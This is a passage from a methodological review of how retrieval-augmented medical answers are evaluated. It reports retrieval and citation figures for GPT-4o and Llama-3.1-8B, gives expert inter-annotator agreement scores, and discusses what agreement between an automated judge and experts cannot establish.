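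2. **Selection:** which of those passages did the model cite?
3. **Answer:** is each of the model's statements correct, and does the answer cover the essential ones?

Only 22% of the retrieved passages supported any essential statement, even in part, and all 16 together covered a third of the essential statements. Of the passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited about half of the relevant passages available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 28%. Retrieval did not improve the answers overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers rated factual fell by up to 6% with retrieval, and Llama-3.1-8B's statements were over 8% less likely to be correct when it cited irrelevant passages.

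These models are well out of date, and a better search tool would probably change the results. The study's more lasting contribution is separating the search stage from the answering stage, because an overall support score would show that the answers were poorly sourced but not whether the search or the model caused the problem. The study did not measure traceability itself, because it counted a passage as relevant if the passage supported something in the reference answer, even if it did not support the sentence that cited it.

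The experts' agreement with each other is also revealing:

| Judgment | Cases labeled twice | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does this reference match this retrieved passage? | 416 | 0.93 |
| Does this passage support this statement? | 1,280 | 0.76 |
| Does the answer cover this essential statement? | 328 | 0.74 |
| Is this statement correct? | 972 | 0.51 |

Experts agreed much more on whether a passage supports a statement than on whether a statement is true. This is some evidence for testing attribution separately from truth, as Rashkin and colleagues proposed. The comparison is a little uneven, because Kim and colleagues merged partial and full support before calculating agreement on passages, which removed one of the harder distinctions. Fewer than 4% of the cases had labels from two experts, so most of the 80,502 judgments each come from only one expert.

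### What expert agreement cannot establish

A judge that agrees with experts assesses the evidence it is given much as they do, but neither can detect what is missing from that evidence. In the quotation study, the annotators labeled pairs of claims and quotations, so neither they nor the judge could tell when a model had cut the patient group out of a quotation. The kappa of 0.86 does not measure how often this happened. Clinicians who read only abstracts similarly miss results that appear only in the full paper.

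Agreement between the judge and the expert on verdicts also doesn't test the earlier steps. If the splitter dropped a condition, or the filter discarded a sentence with clinical advice, neither the judge nor the expert saw the problem. An evaluator has to check those steps separately, as Wu and colleagues did for their splitter.

Experts can agree that a source supports a claim even when the person reading the answer could not tell that from the source. The physicians in the MedAgent-R1 study accepted most one-step inferences because they could make the step themselves. A patient, or a doctor from another specialty, might not be able to. Reviewers should therefore have roughly the same background as the intended readers, or at least mark which verdicts relied on their own knowledge.

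Agreement between experts and the judge does not show that a supported claim is true or right for the patient. Two cardiologists and a judge could all be right that an outdated guideline supports a claim. Whether the cardiologists would act on the claim is a separate question, and judging from Kim and colleagues' study, they would probably agree on it less often.
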